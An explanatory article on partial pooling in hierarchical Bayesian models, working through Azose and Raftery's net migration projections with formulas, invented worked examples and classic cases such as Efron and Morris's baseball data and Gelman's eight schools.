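# Partial pooling in hierarchical Bayesian forecasts: how a common mean shapes country projections

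## What is partial pooling, and why would one country's forecast depend on other countries?

Partial pooling means estimating the same quantity for many groups at once, such as every country's long-run migration rate, so that each estimate depends partly on the group's own data and partly on data from all the others. Statisticians usually do this with a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which each country has its own parameters, drawn from a distribution that all countries share. Demographers have used such models to forecast fertility, life expectancy and migration, and the United Nations adopted them for its official population projections. The models move a country's estimated long-run level from the value its own history suggests toward a common centre, and the shift can be large for a country with an unusual past.

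Forecasters use data from other countries because each country has little of its own. *Bayesian Probabilistic Projection of International Migration* (Azose and Raftery, 2015) projects migration for 197 countries to 2100, using the net migration rate, which is immigrants minus emigrants per year, per thousand inhabitants. It uses 12 observations per country, one for every five-year period between 1950 and 2010, so it projects 90 years ahead from 60 years of data. Fertility forecasters work from similarly short records of the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through current birth rates at every age. A dozen observations are few for estimating where a country's rate tends to settle, how slowly it gets there and how widely it varies along the way.

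### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

An invented country has usable records starting in 1990. Its net migration rates for the four periods since then are 2, 10, 16 and 20 per thousand, which average 12. In this example, the average over all countries is zero. What long-run rate should a forecaster estimate for this country?

With no pooling, the forecaster estimates each country alone and gets 12 per thousand a year for this one. Over 90 years, that inflow would by itself nearly triple the population, and the projection would rest on four observations that may reflect only one construction boom. Complete pooling gives every country the same value, here zero, and so ignores the only direct evidence about this country. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two estimates, with weights determined by the data. If the country's own history gets a weight of 0.6, the estimate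 is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 0 = 7.2 per thousand. The 0.6 is invented too; in a fitted model it depends on how noisy the country's record is and how much countries really differ.

The same problem appears in a standard teaching example from Gelman and Hill's *Multilevel linear models*, which estimates the average level of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, in 85 Minnesota counties. Lac Qui Parle has the highest average, based on measurements from two houses. It may well be a high-radon county, but two houses are poor evidence that it is the highest of all. Small samples produce extreme averages by chance, so ranking unpooled estimates tends to put the places with the least data at the top and bottom. Complete pooling doesn't help either, because it gives every county the same estimate, and the survey was meant to find out which counties have a problem.

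Gelman (2004), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, tested the three methods on these data by removing one house at a time and predicting its radon level from the rest. The typical error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.84 with complete pooling, 0.86 with no pooling and 0.79 with partial pooling. Partial pooling therefore reduced the error by six to eight per cent, a useful but modest improvement. Much of the error in predicting a single house's level comes from differences between houses in the same county, which no way of modelling the counties can remove.

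### The parts of a hierarchical model

A prior is a probability distribution that describes what a forecaster considers plausible for an unknown quantity before looking at the data. A posterior is the distribution obtained by combining the prior with the data using Bayes' theorem. If the prior for a country's long-run migration rate is concentrated near zero and the country's record is weak evidence for a rate of 12, the posterior will lie between the two. In a simple Bayesian analysis, the forecaster supplies the prior. A hierarchical model instead uses the distribution of long-run rates across the world's countries as the prior for each country, and estimates that distribution together with the model's other unknowns.

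Azose and Raftery's migration model has three levels. The first describes how one country's rate moves through time, as a first-order autoregressive series:

next rate − μ_c = φ_c × (latest rate − μ_c) + random shock

Here μ_c is the long-run mean of country c, the level around which its rate should fluctuate in the distant future. The persistence φ_c is the share of a deviation from that mean that remains in the next period. With a persistence of 0.5, a country now 8 per thousand above its long-run mean will on average be 4 above it after five years, 2 after ten and 1 after fifteen.

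The second level links the countries by drawing all their long-run means from one normal distribution, whose mean λ is the common centre and whose standard deviation τ is the between-country spread. The size of each country's random shocks also comes from a shared distribution. For persistence, Azose and Raftery gave every country the same fixed prior, uniform between 0 and 1, so the estimate for one country does not inform the estimate for another. The third level sets very wide priors for λ and τ. The prior for λ runs from −100 to 100 per thousand, so the finding that the common centre is close to zero came from the data.

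To make a forecast, a computer draws many sets of parameter values from the posterior and uses each set to simulate a future path for every country. The middle of a country's simulated paths is its point forecast. A range that holds, for example, 80 per cent of the paths is an 80 per cent prediction interval, meant to contain the actual outcome with 80 per cent probability. Forecasters check these intervals by their coverage, the share of actual outcomes that fell inside them.

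The second level assumes that the countries' long-run means are exchangeable. The British statisticians Dennis Lindley and Adrian Smith built their theory of these models on this assumption in 1972. *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model* defines prior opinion about a set of parameters as exchangeable if it would stay the same under any reshuffling of their labels. For countries, this means that before seeing the data, the forecaster has no reason to expect a higher long-run mean in one country, such as Denmark, than in another, such as Nicaragua. The means themselves need not be equal or even similar.

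Forecasters often have reason to treat some countries differently from others. Lindley and Smith gave the example of a field trial in which some crop varieties are established controls and the others are experimental. Treating all the varieties as interchangeable would make no sense, so they suggested assuming exchangeability only within each group. They insisted that anyone using their estimates must first judge whether the assumption is realistic. A demographer has much the same reason to distinguish a Gulf state that depends on foreign labour from a large country that few people enter or leave relative to its size.

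### Shrinkage and reversion over time

These models move values toward a mean in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both can end near the same number. Shrinkage happens during estimation and pulls the estimate of a country's long-run mean, μ_c, from the value based on its own data alone toward the centre common to all countries. Reversion moves the projected series over time from its latest value toward μ_c, at a speed set by the persistence φ_c.

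The invented country's latest rate is 20 per thousand. Suppose its persistence is 0.5 under all three kinds of pooling, so that only the long-run mean differs.

| Net migration rate per thousand | No pooling | Partial pooling | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run mean | 12 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 2005–2010 (observed) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2010–2015 | 16 | 13.6 | 10 |
| 2015–2020 | 14 | 10.4 | 5 |
| 2025–2030 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
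| 2095–2100 | 12 | 7.2 | 0 |

Each column shows reversion, which happens even without pooling, since a country estimated alone still falls from 20 to 12. Comparing values across a row shows the effect of pooling. The gap between no pooling and partial pooling is 2.4 per thousand in the first projected period and reaches the full 4.8 by the end of the century, when the latest observation has almost no influence and the projection is almost exactly the long-run mean. The other countries therefore matter least for a forecast of the next five years and most for a forecast of 2100. Critics who think a projection falls too fast from its current level are disputing persistence, while those who object to where it ends up are disputing the long-run mean and perhaps shrinkage.

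### Where the idea came from

The mathematics behind partial pooling is older than its use in demography. Given one noisy measurement of each of several unrelated quantities, the obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that with three or more quantities, some other estimator has a smaller expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. The result surprised Stein, who had been convinced that the usual procedure could not be improved on. Five years later James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula that pulls all the measurements toward a fixed point. The guarantee covers only the total error, and Stein had already warned that some of the individual estimates must get worse.

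Stein's method pulled estimates toward an arbitrary point. Lindley suggested using the average of the measurements instead, and the common mean in the country models comes directly from this idea. His 1972 paper with Smith then gave the method a Bayesian basis, with parameters at one level and the distribution of those parameters at the next. *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024) dates the modern development of hierarchical models from that paper.

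Lindley and Smith also reported a study by Melvin Novick and colleagues that closely resembles the problem of short national records. Novick's team predicted students' grades at 22 American colleges from four entrance tests, fitting equations to the students of 1968 and checking them on those of 1969. With all the 1968 data, partial pooling barely reduced the mean squared error, from 0.560 with separate equations for each college to 0.550. With a random quarter of the data, the error was 0.621 for separate equations but 0.560 with pooling, the same as for separate equations fitted to all the data. Lindley and Smith cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from one study, but the results fit the theory, which implies that pooling helps much more where each group's record is short than where it is long.

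Many statisticians still doubted that the method was worth the trouble. John Tukey, one of the most influential of them, said at a meeting in 1972 that the savings would not exceed ten per cent in practice. Efron and Morris (1975) responded in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* by testing the method on baseball data. They used the records of 18 major league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season to predict each player's batting average, the share of his official turns at bat that produce a hit, over the rest of the season. They deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they wanted at least one extreme case that the method should handle poorly.

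The unpooled prediction for each player was his own early average. The pooled prediction gave that average a weight of about 0.21 and the average of all 18 players a weight of 0.79, after a transformation that makes the noise nearly equal for everyone. Five of the players show the range of results:

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Pooled prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
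| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

On the transformed scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the early averages and 5.01 for the pooled predictions, a ratio of 3.5. The pooled prediction was closer for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente was one of the three exceptions, but his early average was only slightly closer. Efron and Morris pointed out that his record in earlier years had already shown that he was exceptional, so anyone who knew baseball had a reason not to treat him as interchangeable with the other 17.

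This famous baseball example slightly overstates the benefit of partial pooling. Complete pooling, which predicts the same group average for all 18 players, gives a total squared error of about 5.7, calculated from Efron and Morris's printed values. Most of the gain therefore came from not relying on each player's 45 at-bats alone, and rather little came from the exact compromise between the player's average and the group's. Complete pooling would work much less well for countries, because their migration rates differ far more than major league hitters' averages do. The example also assumes that each player has one true average all season, so it illustrates shrinkage but not change over time.

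*Multi-Goal Prior Selection* (2019) lists other early applications, such as estimating false fire alarms in New York City and the incomes of small places in the United States. In these cases too, each unit had too little data for a reliable estimate on its own.

Efron and Morris's method differs from the models that demographers now use in that it estimates the spread between players from the data and then treats the estimate as exact. This shortcut is called empirical Bayes. Lindley strongly objected to it, and Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) defend the substance of his objection in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*. Treating the estimate as exact ignores uncertainty about the shared distribution, so the resulting intervals are too narrow. By their account, the harm is small when there are many groups with modest noise in each, but can be serious when the groups are few and noisy.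 Azose and Raftery's third level avoids the shortcut by giving λ and τ distributions of their own. With 197 countries, the shortcut might have done little harm, but the noise is not modest, since each country has only a dozen observations, some of them from wars and refugee crises.

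## How does the model decide how far to pull each country?

The example assumed a weight of 0.6 on the invented country's own data, so its average rate of 12 per thousand kept 60 per cent of its distance from zero. A fitted model instead calculates that weight from the noise in the country's record and the spread between countries.

### The weight formula

The simplest version is the normal-normal model, which has a normal distribution at each of its two levels. Röver and Friede (2020), in *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation*, set it out for clinical studies, but the algebra is the same for countries. Suppose a country's own record gives an estimate m_c of its long-run mean μ_c, and suppose for now that the forecaster knows λ and τ. The model then consists of two statements:

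m_c = μ_c + sampling error, with variance v_c

μ_c = λ + the country's true difference from the centre, with variance τ²

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density of μ_c is proportional to the product of the two normal densities. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of that product is minus one half of

(m_c − μ_c)²/v_c + (μ_c − λ)²/τ²

The first term grows as μ_c moves away from the country's own estimate, and the second grows as it moves away from the common centre. The most plausible μ_c makes the sum as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

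(m_c − μ_c)/v_c = (μ_c − λ)/τ²

and solving for μ_c gives the pooled mean:

pooled mean = w_c × m_c + (1 − w_c) × λ, with w_c = τ²/(τ² + v_c)

The posterior is also normal, so its peak is its mean. Its variance is w_c × v_c, which is always smaller than v_c. *Using phase II data for the analysis of phase III studies* (2016) describes this gain in precision for clinical trials, and adds that shrinkage is small for large trials and noticeable only if τ is small or moderate.

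The weight does not depend on a country's own estimate m_c or on its population. Two countries with equally precise records keep the same share of their distance from the centre, so one that starts 30 per thousand away moves ten times as far as one that starts 3 per thousand away. A large country gets a higher weight only if its rates are less noisy.

### Why a persistent series says little about its own mean

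If a country's observations were independent, v_c would be the variance of one observation divided by their number. Migration rates are not independent, because part of each period's deviation carries over into the next. Writing r_t for the rate in period t and ε_t for its random shock, the autoregressive equation rearranges to

r_t − φ_c × r_{t−1} = (1 − φ_c) × μ_c + ε_t

Dividing both sides by 1 − φ_c leaves μ_c on its own:

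(r_t − φ_c × r_{t−1})/(1 − φ_c) = μ_c + ε_t/(1 − φ_c)

Each pair of consecutive observations therefore gives one measurement of the long-run mean, with error variance σ²/(1 − φ_c)², where σ is the standard deviation of the country's shocks. A record of n observations contains n − 1 such pairs, and their shocks are independent, so the average of the measurements has variance

v_c = σ²/[(n − 1)(1 − φ_c)²]

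This expression assumes that persistence and σ are known and that the first observation is a fixed starting point. LibreTexts' *Estimation of the Mean* derives almost the same expression for the plain average of a long series, with n in place of n − 1.

The factor (1 − φ_c)² has a large effect on how far the model pulls each country. The table uses illustrative values of 3 per thousand for the standard deviation of the shocks, 4 for the between-country spread and 12 for the number of observations. The last column also assumes that the country's own estimate is 20 per thousand and the common centre is zero.

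| Persistence | Sampling variance v_c | Own-data weight w_c | Pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 19.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.27 | 0.83 | 16.6 |
| 0.8 | 20.45 | 0.44 | 8.8 |

All three countries have 60 years of data and equally large shocks. The model still pulls the country with a persistence of 0.8 more than halfway to the centre, because a persistent series can spend decades on one side of its mean. Twelve high readings in a row may come from a high long-run mean or from one large shock that is still fading. Estimating this country's mean as precisely as that of the country with no persistence would take 25 times as many pairs of observations, or nearly 1,400 years of data.

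High persistence has two opposite effects on the projection. It keeps the projected rate near its latest value for longer, since 41 per cent of a deviation remains after 20 years at a persistence of 0.8. It also lowers the weight on the country's own data, so the level the projection eventually approaches depends more on other countries' data.

Persistence changes the own estimate as well as its precision. The invented country recorded 2, 10, 16 and 20 per thousand, and the plain average of 12 ignores the order of those values. With a persistence of 0.5, the three pairs of successive values give measurements of 18, 22 and 24, which average 21.3, higher than any rate the country has recorded. A series that keeps climbing even though half of each deviation should disappear is probably heading for a level above it. With a persistence of 0.8, the own estimate is 39.3, which few demographers would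 believe. Shrinkage pulls both estimates toward the common centre. With the same σ and τ and a centre of zero, the own-data weight is 0.57 at a persistence of 0.5 and 0.18 at 0.8, giving pooled means of 12.2 and 6.9. The pooled mean is lower at 0.8 because the own estimate, though higher, is much less precise.

The treatment of the first observation can noticeably change the weight on a country's own data. If a forecaster assumes that the series had already settled into its long-run pattern when the record began, the first observation is a further measurement of μ_c, with variance σ²/(1 − φ_c²). Including it raises the weight from 0.44 to 0.59 at a persistence of 0.8, but only from 0.83 to 0.86 at 0.5. The assumption is doubtful for migration because the records begin in 1950, when many countries were still resettling people displaced by war. Azose and Raftery's equations describe only the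 step from one period to the next and don't specify a distribution for the first observation.

### When persistence is unknown

In practice a forecaster must estimate persistence from the same dozen observations, which causes problems when persistence is close to 1. At exactly 1, the term (1 − φ_c) × μ_c is zero, so the long-run mean drops out of the equation. The series is then a random walk and has no level to return to.

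Schotman and van Dijk (1991), in *A Bayesian analysis of the unit root in real exchange rates*, showed how badly this can affect the analysis of a single series. If the forecaster allows for a random walk and uses a flat prior for the mean, treating all values as equally plausible, the posterior probability of a random walk goes to one whatever the data are. Near a persistence of 1, almost any long-run mean fits the record about equally well, and under a flat prior the support from all those means adds up without limit. In *On Bayesian Routes to Unit Roots*, also from 1991, they found the same problem in a model with a trend and concluded that testing for a random walk requires an informative prior.

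In a hierarchical model, the distribution that all countries share acts as a prior on each country's mean. Because τ, the spread of that distribution, is finite, wildly implausible means get little prior weight, and support for a persistence near 1 stays limited. A forecaster who wanted no pooling would still need outside information about the mean.

Placing the prior on the long-run mean itself also matters. An autoregressive equation can instead have an intercept, equal to (1 − φ_c) × μ_c, but a prior that looks harmless for the intercept can imply extreme long-run means when persistence is high. Schotman found that estimates of persistence can be very sensitive to how strongly the prior links persistence and the mean. The long-run mean is also the more natural choice for forecasters, who often have some idea of where a series should settle. In a working paper for Sweden's central bank,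 Villani developed methods for putting such beliefs into models of several economic series at once, and noted that they may be crucial for forecasts at long horizons.

### From complete pooling to no pooling

The between-country spread determines where a model lies between the two extremes. As τ approaches zero, every own-data weight approaches zero and all countries get the same long-run mean. As τ grows without limit, the weights approach one and each country keeps its own estimate. With the same σ and n as before, the weights change as follows:

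| Between-country spread τ | Persistence 0 | Persistence 0.5 | Persistence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Without limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same τ can therefore produce nearly complete pooling for one country and almost none for another. When τ² equals a country's sampling variance, the model gives equal weight to the country's own data and the common mean.

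A researcher who distrusts the estimated amount of pooling can also adjust it directly. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) adds a multiplier to the strength of the pull. Setting it to zero leaves the groups separate, and setting it to one gives the ordinary hierarchical model. At any fixed positive setting, the groups with the least precise data still move the largest share of their distance to the centre.

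### Learning the centre and the spread from all countries

So far we have treated λ and τ as known. The course notes *Hierarchical models* list three ways to handle such quantities: fix them in advance, estimate them and plug in the estimates, or give them a probability distribution. In the last two, we use the data to learn about λ and τ, starting from the distribution that the model implies for each country's own estimate. That estimate varies around λ because of true differences between countries, with variance τ², and sampling error, with variance v_c, so its total variance is τ² + v_c.

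For a given τ, the best estimate of the common centre is a weighted average of the countries' own estimates, with weights proportional to 1/(τ² + v_c). With τ = 4, a country with a persistence of 0.8 gets a little under half the weight of one with no persistence. As τ increases, sampling error matters less and the estimate approaches the unweighted average over countries. Population doesn't affect the weights, so a small island state counts as much as China if its record is equally precise.

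The model estimates the spread across countries, τ, by comparing how much the countries' own estimates vary with how much they would vary from noise alone. Suppose every country has a persistence of 0.5, and so a sampling variance of 3.3, and the countries' own estimates have a variance of 19.3. Subtracting 3.3 from 19.3 gives an estimate of 16 for τ², so the estimate of τ is 4.

This subtraction is more reliable with more countries. With 197 countries, a range of two standard errors around the estimate puts τ between about 3.5 and 4.5, and the own-data weight between 0.79 and 0.86. With eight countries, τ could be anywhere from zero to about 6 and the weight anywhere from zero to 0.92, so the forecaster could hardly tell from the data whether to pool completely or barely at all.

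When a model pools many countries, an unusual country's distance from the centre does very little to weaken the pull on it. When there are few units, one that disagrees with the rest raises the estimate of τ, which weakens the pull on it. Röver and Friede illustrate this with a study of 25 patients and another of 400. The small study's weight in its own pooled estimate was 29 per cent when the two results agreed, 38 per cent when they differed moderately and 63 per cent when they differed a lot. Among 197 countries, one that lies 20 per thousand from the centre adds only about 2 to the estimate of τ². In the illustrative example, this raises its weight from 0.44 to 0.47 at a persistence of 0.8.

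### Plugging in estimates or averaging over them

Empirical Bayes puts the single best estimates of λ and τ into the weight formula. Full Bayes averages the results over all plausible pairs of values, weighting each pair by its posterior probability. Röver and Friede show that the averaged estimate is still a weighted average of the units' own results, and that each weight is the average of the weights at different values of τ.

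Plugging in a single value of τ², the between-country variance, gives a different result from full Bayes when τ² is uncertain. Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to τ² = 4 and τ² = 28, and a country has a sampling variance of 3.3, an own estimate of 20 and a common centre of zero. Plugging in the average, τ² = 16, puts a weight of 0.83 on the country's own estimate and gives a pooled mean of 16.6. Full Bayes averages the weights at the two values, 0.55 and 0.89, which gives a weight of 0.72 and a pooled mean of 14.4. It shrinks the estimate more here because the low τ² reduces the weight by more than the high τ² raises it.

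The effect on the stated uncertainty is larger. With the plug-in value of τ, the posterior standard deviation is 1.6 per thousand. Full Bayes raises it to 3.8 because it also includes the difference between the pooled means at the low and high values of τ, which are 11.0 and 17.9. Leaving out this difference produces the overly narrow intervals that critics of empirical Bayes object to.

Empirical Bayes can also fail when there are few units. If the units' own estimates vary less than expected from noise alone, subtracting the noise variance leaves nothing for τ², so τ² is estimated as zero and pooling is complete. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, a 2018 post on Andrew Gelman's blog, recommends a prior that keeps such point estimates from being exactly zero but lets them come arbitrarily close. Full Bayes avoids the problem by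 averaging over larger values of τ as well, even when zero is the most likely value.

For models with hundreds of parameters, no formula gives the full average, so forecasters use Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that draws a long sequence of parameter values whose frequencies match the posterior. Azose and Raftery used a program called JAGS (Just Another Gibbs Sampler). A Gibbs sampler updates one group of parameters at a time while holding the others fixed. In outline, it first draws each country's long-run mean from a normal distribution centred on the pooled mean, using the current values of λ, τ, σ_c and φ_c. It then draws λ from a distribution centred on the average of those 197 means, and τ from one that depends on how widely they spread. Finally, it updates each country's persistence and shock variance and repeats the cycle. After thousands of cycles, the saved draws reflect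 the uncertainty about τ because every cycle used a different value of it.

The single weight in the formula is also a simplification because a model that pools several coefficients per country needs a matrix of weights, as information about one coefficient affects the others. *Forecasting with panel data* (2024) compares empirical Bayes with a method that chooses the best combination of individual and pooled forecasts for each unit. The two sets of weights are the same only when the forecast uses a single explanatory variable.

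### Does the prior on the spread matter?

Full Bayes needs a prior for τ, so the forecaster may only have moved an arbitrary choice up one level. Whether this is so depends mostly on the number of units. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, examined the question with data on SAT coaching programmes in eight schools. The SAT is an American university entrance test scored from 200 to 800, and τ is the standard deviation of the programmes' true effects.

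Under a uniform prior on τ, the posterior covered values up to about 20 points, with a thin tail beyond. Gelman then tried the inverse-gamma distribution, which many researchers preferred because it simplified the computation. One common version puts most of its weight on values of τ between 0.5 and 5. The posterior took almost the same shape as this prior, so the schools' estimates moved much closer together. Another version, which researchers chose because it was supposed to contain almost no information, concentrated τ even more sharply near zero.

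The data can never rule out τ = 0, because sampling error alone could explain any differences between the schools, however unlikely that is. A prior with a tall peak near zero can therefore dominate the result, and making the prior vaguer in the usual way only sharpens the peak.

A uniform prior has the opposite weakness when there are very few groups. With one or two, it leads to an infinite τ and no shrinkage, which recalls Stein's finding that pooling is guaranteed to help only with three or more quantities. Gelman repeated the analysis with three of the eight schools and got a posterior for τ that stretched far past 100 points, the most he considered realistic. A half-Cauchy prior, which declines gently, removed most of the implausible values. He recommended starting with a uniform prior unless there are fewer than about five groups. By 2018, the post on his blog reported a preference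 for half-normal priors, which fall off faster.

Later work mostly supports his warnings. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, also advise against inverse-gamma priors. They find that the choice of prior usually matters little with many units but can be crucial with a few. They add that overestimating τ is often less harmful than underestimating it, because it leaves each unit closer to its own data. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that a clinical trial typically has too few subgroups to determine τ, and suggests somewhat more informative priors. The simulation results in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) are more mixed. Half-t priors, which include the half-Cauchy, gave less biased estimates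 of the spread in most settings, but inverse-gamma priors generally achieved similar coverage with shorter intervals.

Azose and Raftery gave τ a uniform prior from 0 to 100 per thousand, consistent with Gelman's advice, and 197 countries provide enough data to outweigh that prior. In *Projection and Estimation of International Migration*, Azose (2016) reported that fixing λ at zero changed the predictions only slightly. He also explained that the model estimates the shared distributions partly to encourage more shrinkage toward a global mean. The prior on τ would matter much more if a forecast pooled only a small group of countries, such as the six Gulf monarchies.

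### Pooling the size of the shocks

Azose and Raftery give the countries' shock variances σ_c² a shared inverse-gamma distribution, and the model estimates its two parameters, a and b, from the data for all 197 countries. This is a safer use of the inverse-gamma than the one Gelman criticised, because those data determine its shape.

The algebra again gives a weighted average. If the forecaster knows a country's long-run mean and persistence, its n − 1 shocks have an observed average square s_c², and the posterior mean of the variance is

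pooled variance = u × s_c² + (1 − u) × b/(a − 1), with u = (n − 1)/(n − 1 + 2(a − 1))

Here b/(a − 1) is the average variance across countries. The weight u depends only on the length of the record and on a, which is larger when countries' variances are more alike. Azose and Raftery limited a to between 1 and 10, so with 12 observations a country's own data get a weight of at least 0.38.

Averaging variances affects quiet countries much more than volatile ones. If a = 3 and the average variance is 9, u is 0.73. A country whose shocks have had a standard deviation of 0.3 per thousand then gets a pooled standard deviation of about 1.6, five times its own. A country with a standard deviation of 10 drops only to 8.7.

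India is a real example of a country with stable migration. Its net migration rate has historically stayed below about 1 per thousand in either direction, but its 95 per cent prediction interval widens to roughly 3 per thousand on each side of zero. Azose and Raftery attribute the extra width to pooling and report the same inflation for China. They consider it realistic because migration in the largest countries has been becoming more like migration elsewhere. This is a judgement about the future, since India's own record contains nothing so variable. When Azose replaced the shared distribution with a fixed, very vague prior for each country's variance, the predictions again changed little, so pooling the variances probably has a large effect only for a few unusually stable countries.

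Pooling can also correct errors in the other direction. Gelman estimated nine sources of variation in an agricultural-style experiment, several from four or fewer independent comparisons. Separate uniform priors left very large values possible for many of them. A shared distribution considerably lowered the upper ends of the intervals but changed most of the middle estimates little. Hu and Hwang (2015), in *A new approach for analyzing panel AR(1) series*, pooled both the means and the variances of many short autoregressive series to test each one's persistence. In every simulation setting, the pooled tests detected departures from the hypothesised persistence more often on average than the standard test, including in some settings where the shared distribution was wrong or the series depended on one another.

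## Why do projected net migration rates move back toward zero?

Azose and Raftery's model projects that net migration rates will move back toward zero in most countries with high net immigration or emigration, even where those rates have been growing for decades. In the model, each country's rate returns over time to its long-run mean, and pooling pulls that mean toward a centre shared by all countries, which the model estimates from the data to be close to zero.

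### The full model

Azose and Raftery modelled migration rates rather than numbers of migrants because the variability of the numbers grows roughly in proportion to a country's population. In the full specification below, N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, U is a uniform distribution between two limits, and IG is the inverse-gamma distribution.

| Level | Quantity | Specification |
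|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rate in each period | r_t − μ_c = φ_c × (r_{t−1} − μ_c) + ε_t |
| 1 | Random shock | ε_t ~ N(0, σ_c²) |
| 2 | Long-run mean | μ_c ~ N(λ, τ²) |
| 2 | Persistence | φ_c ~ U(0, 1) |
| 2 | Shock variance | σ_c² ~ IG(a, b) |
| 3 | Common centre | λ ~ U(−100, 100) |
| 3 | Between-country spread | τ ~ U(0, 100) |
| 3 | First variance parameter | a ~ U(1, 10) |
| 3 | Second variance parameter | b ~ U(0, 100(a − 1)) |

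The prior for b depends on a so that the average shock variance, b/(a − 1), is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100. This allows typical shocks of up to 10 per thousand.

The model pools long-run means and shock variances but not persistence. Azose, Sevcikova and Raftery (2024), in *Bayesian Projection of Migration*, document bayesMig, a software package that fits the model. In its code, the file *R/mcmc_update.R* draws a country's persistence from a distribution centred on

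Σ (r_{t−1} − μ_c)(r_t − μ_c) / Σ (r_{t−1} − μ_c)²

and cut off at 0 and 1. The formula contains only the country's own rates and its current long-run mean.

Other countries can still affect persistence indirectly, because they help determine μ_c. Suppose a country's rate alternates between −5 and −7 for 12 periods. With a long-run mean of −6, the formula gives −1, so the sampler draws a persistence near the lower limit of zero. With a mean of −3, every observation lies on the same side of the mean, and the formula gives about 0.85. A record this steady would leave little doubt that the mean is −6. When the record is less clear, pulling the mean toward zero also tends to raise the estimated persistence, so the projection has further to move but moves more slowly.

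### From the latest rate to the common centre

Applying the first-level equation repeatedly gives the expected rate after h periods. Future shocks average zero, so each period simply multiplies the remaining deviation by φ_c:

expected rate = μ_c + φ_c^h × (latest rate − μ_c)

If we replace μ_c with the pooled mean from the weight formula, the forecast becomes a weighted average of three numbers:

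expected rate = φ_c^h × latest rate + (1 − φ_c^h) × w_c × own estimate + (1 − φ_c^h) × (1 − w_c) × λ

At first, nearly all the weight is on the latest rate. As that weight declines, it shifts to the country's own estimate and the common centre in the ratio w_c to 1 − w_c.

An invented country has a latest net migration rate of −8 per thousand, a mean of −6 estimated from its own data, and a persistence of 0.8 per five-year period. As before, the shocks have a standard deviation of 3, the between-country spread is 4, and there are 12 observations, so the country's own estimate has a weight of 0.44. With a common centre of zero, the pooled mean is −2.6.

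| Years ahead | Weight on latest rate | Weight on common centre | Forecast with pooling | Forecast without pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.11 | −6.9 | −7.6 |
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −4.4 | −6.7 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.50 | −3.2 | −6.2 |
| 90 | 0.02 | 0.55 | −2.7 | −6.0 |

Without pooling, the country is projected to be losing 6 people per thousand a year at the end of the century, compared with fewer than 3 with pooling. The pooled forecast moves toward zero but levels off at −2.6 because the model gives some weight to the country's own history at every horizon. It would reach zero only under complete pooling.

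Some projections move away from zero. If this country's latest rate were −1 and its own estimate were −10, the pooled mean would be −4.4, and the model would project growing net emigration. For most countries with extreme latest rates, projections move toward zero because those rates are further from zero than the countries' pooled means.

The return to a long-run mean is an assumption of the model. The prior keeps persistence below 1, which rules out a random walk, so every country's rate must eventually return to some level, and the data can only determine how quickly. Azose and Raftery report that autoregressive models with longer memory did not predict significantly better. They also acknowledge that choosing one form of model in advance leaves out a source of uncertainty, which would make the prediction intervals too narrow if rates stopped returning to a long-run mean.

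A practical argument for the assumption is that extreme rates can't last long without absurd results. A country that loses 8 per thousand a year for 90 years loses about half its population through migration alone. Even with reversion, Azose and Raftery worried that feeding their simulated migration back into population projections could empty some Pacific islands or produce impossibly fast population growth in the Middle East. They suggested discarding paths with large flows in one direction for too long.

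Azose notes that an established migrant community is one of the strongest predictors of further migration, since it makes moving easier for those who follow. This implies that migration rates are highly persistent, which he gives as a reason for using an autoregressive model. But we can't infer from this persistence what level the rate will eventually reach.

Uncertainty about persistence slows the projected return to the long-run mean. A forecaster who knew that persistence (φ) was 0.5 would expect less than 0.001 per cent of today's deviation to remain after 18 five-year periods (90 years). With only the uniform prior, the forecaster would expect about 5 per cent to remain, because the average of φ^h over values of φ from 0 to 1 is 1/(h + 1), where h is the number of periods. The model simulates paths with many values of persistence, and those with high persistence keep the average away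 from the long-run mean for longer.

### Why is the common centre near zero?

Net migration adds up to zero for the world because every immigrant to one country is an emigrant from another. This guarantees an average rate of zero only if countries are weighted by population. The common centre weights all countries equally, so the zero total alone can't explain why projected rates move back toward zero.

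We can write the relation between the two averages exactly. Since population times rate adds up to zero over all countries,

0 = average population × average rate + covariance of population and rate

and therefore

average rate = −(covariance of population and rate)/(average population)

The unweighted average is zero only if population and migration rate are uncorrelated across countries. Suppose the world has two countries, one with 100 million people and one with 10 million. If 100,000 people move each year from the large one to the small one, the rates are −1 and +10 per thousand. The weighted average is zero, but the unweighted average is +4.5.

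The real figures are similar. In 2005–2010, net migration rates averaged −0.97 per thousand in the 46 least-developed countries in Azose and Raftery's study and +2.64 in the other 151. The unweighted mean across all 197 countries was therefore about +1.8, so the accounting rule can't by itself explain a common centre near zero.

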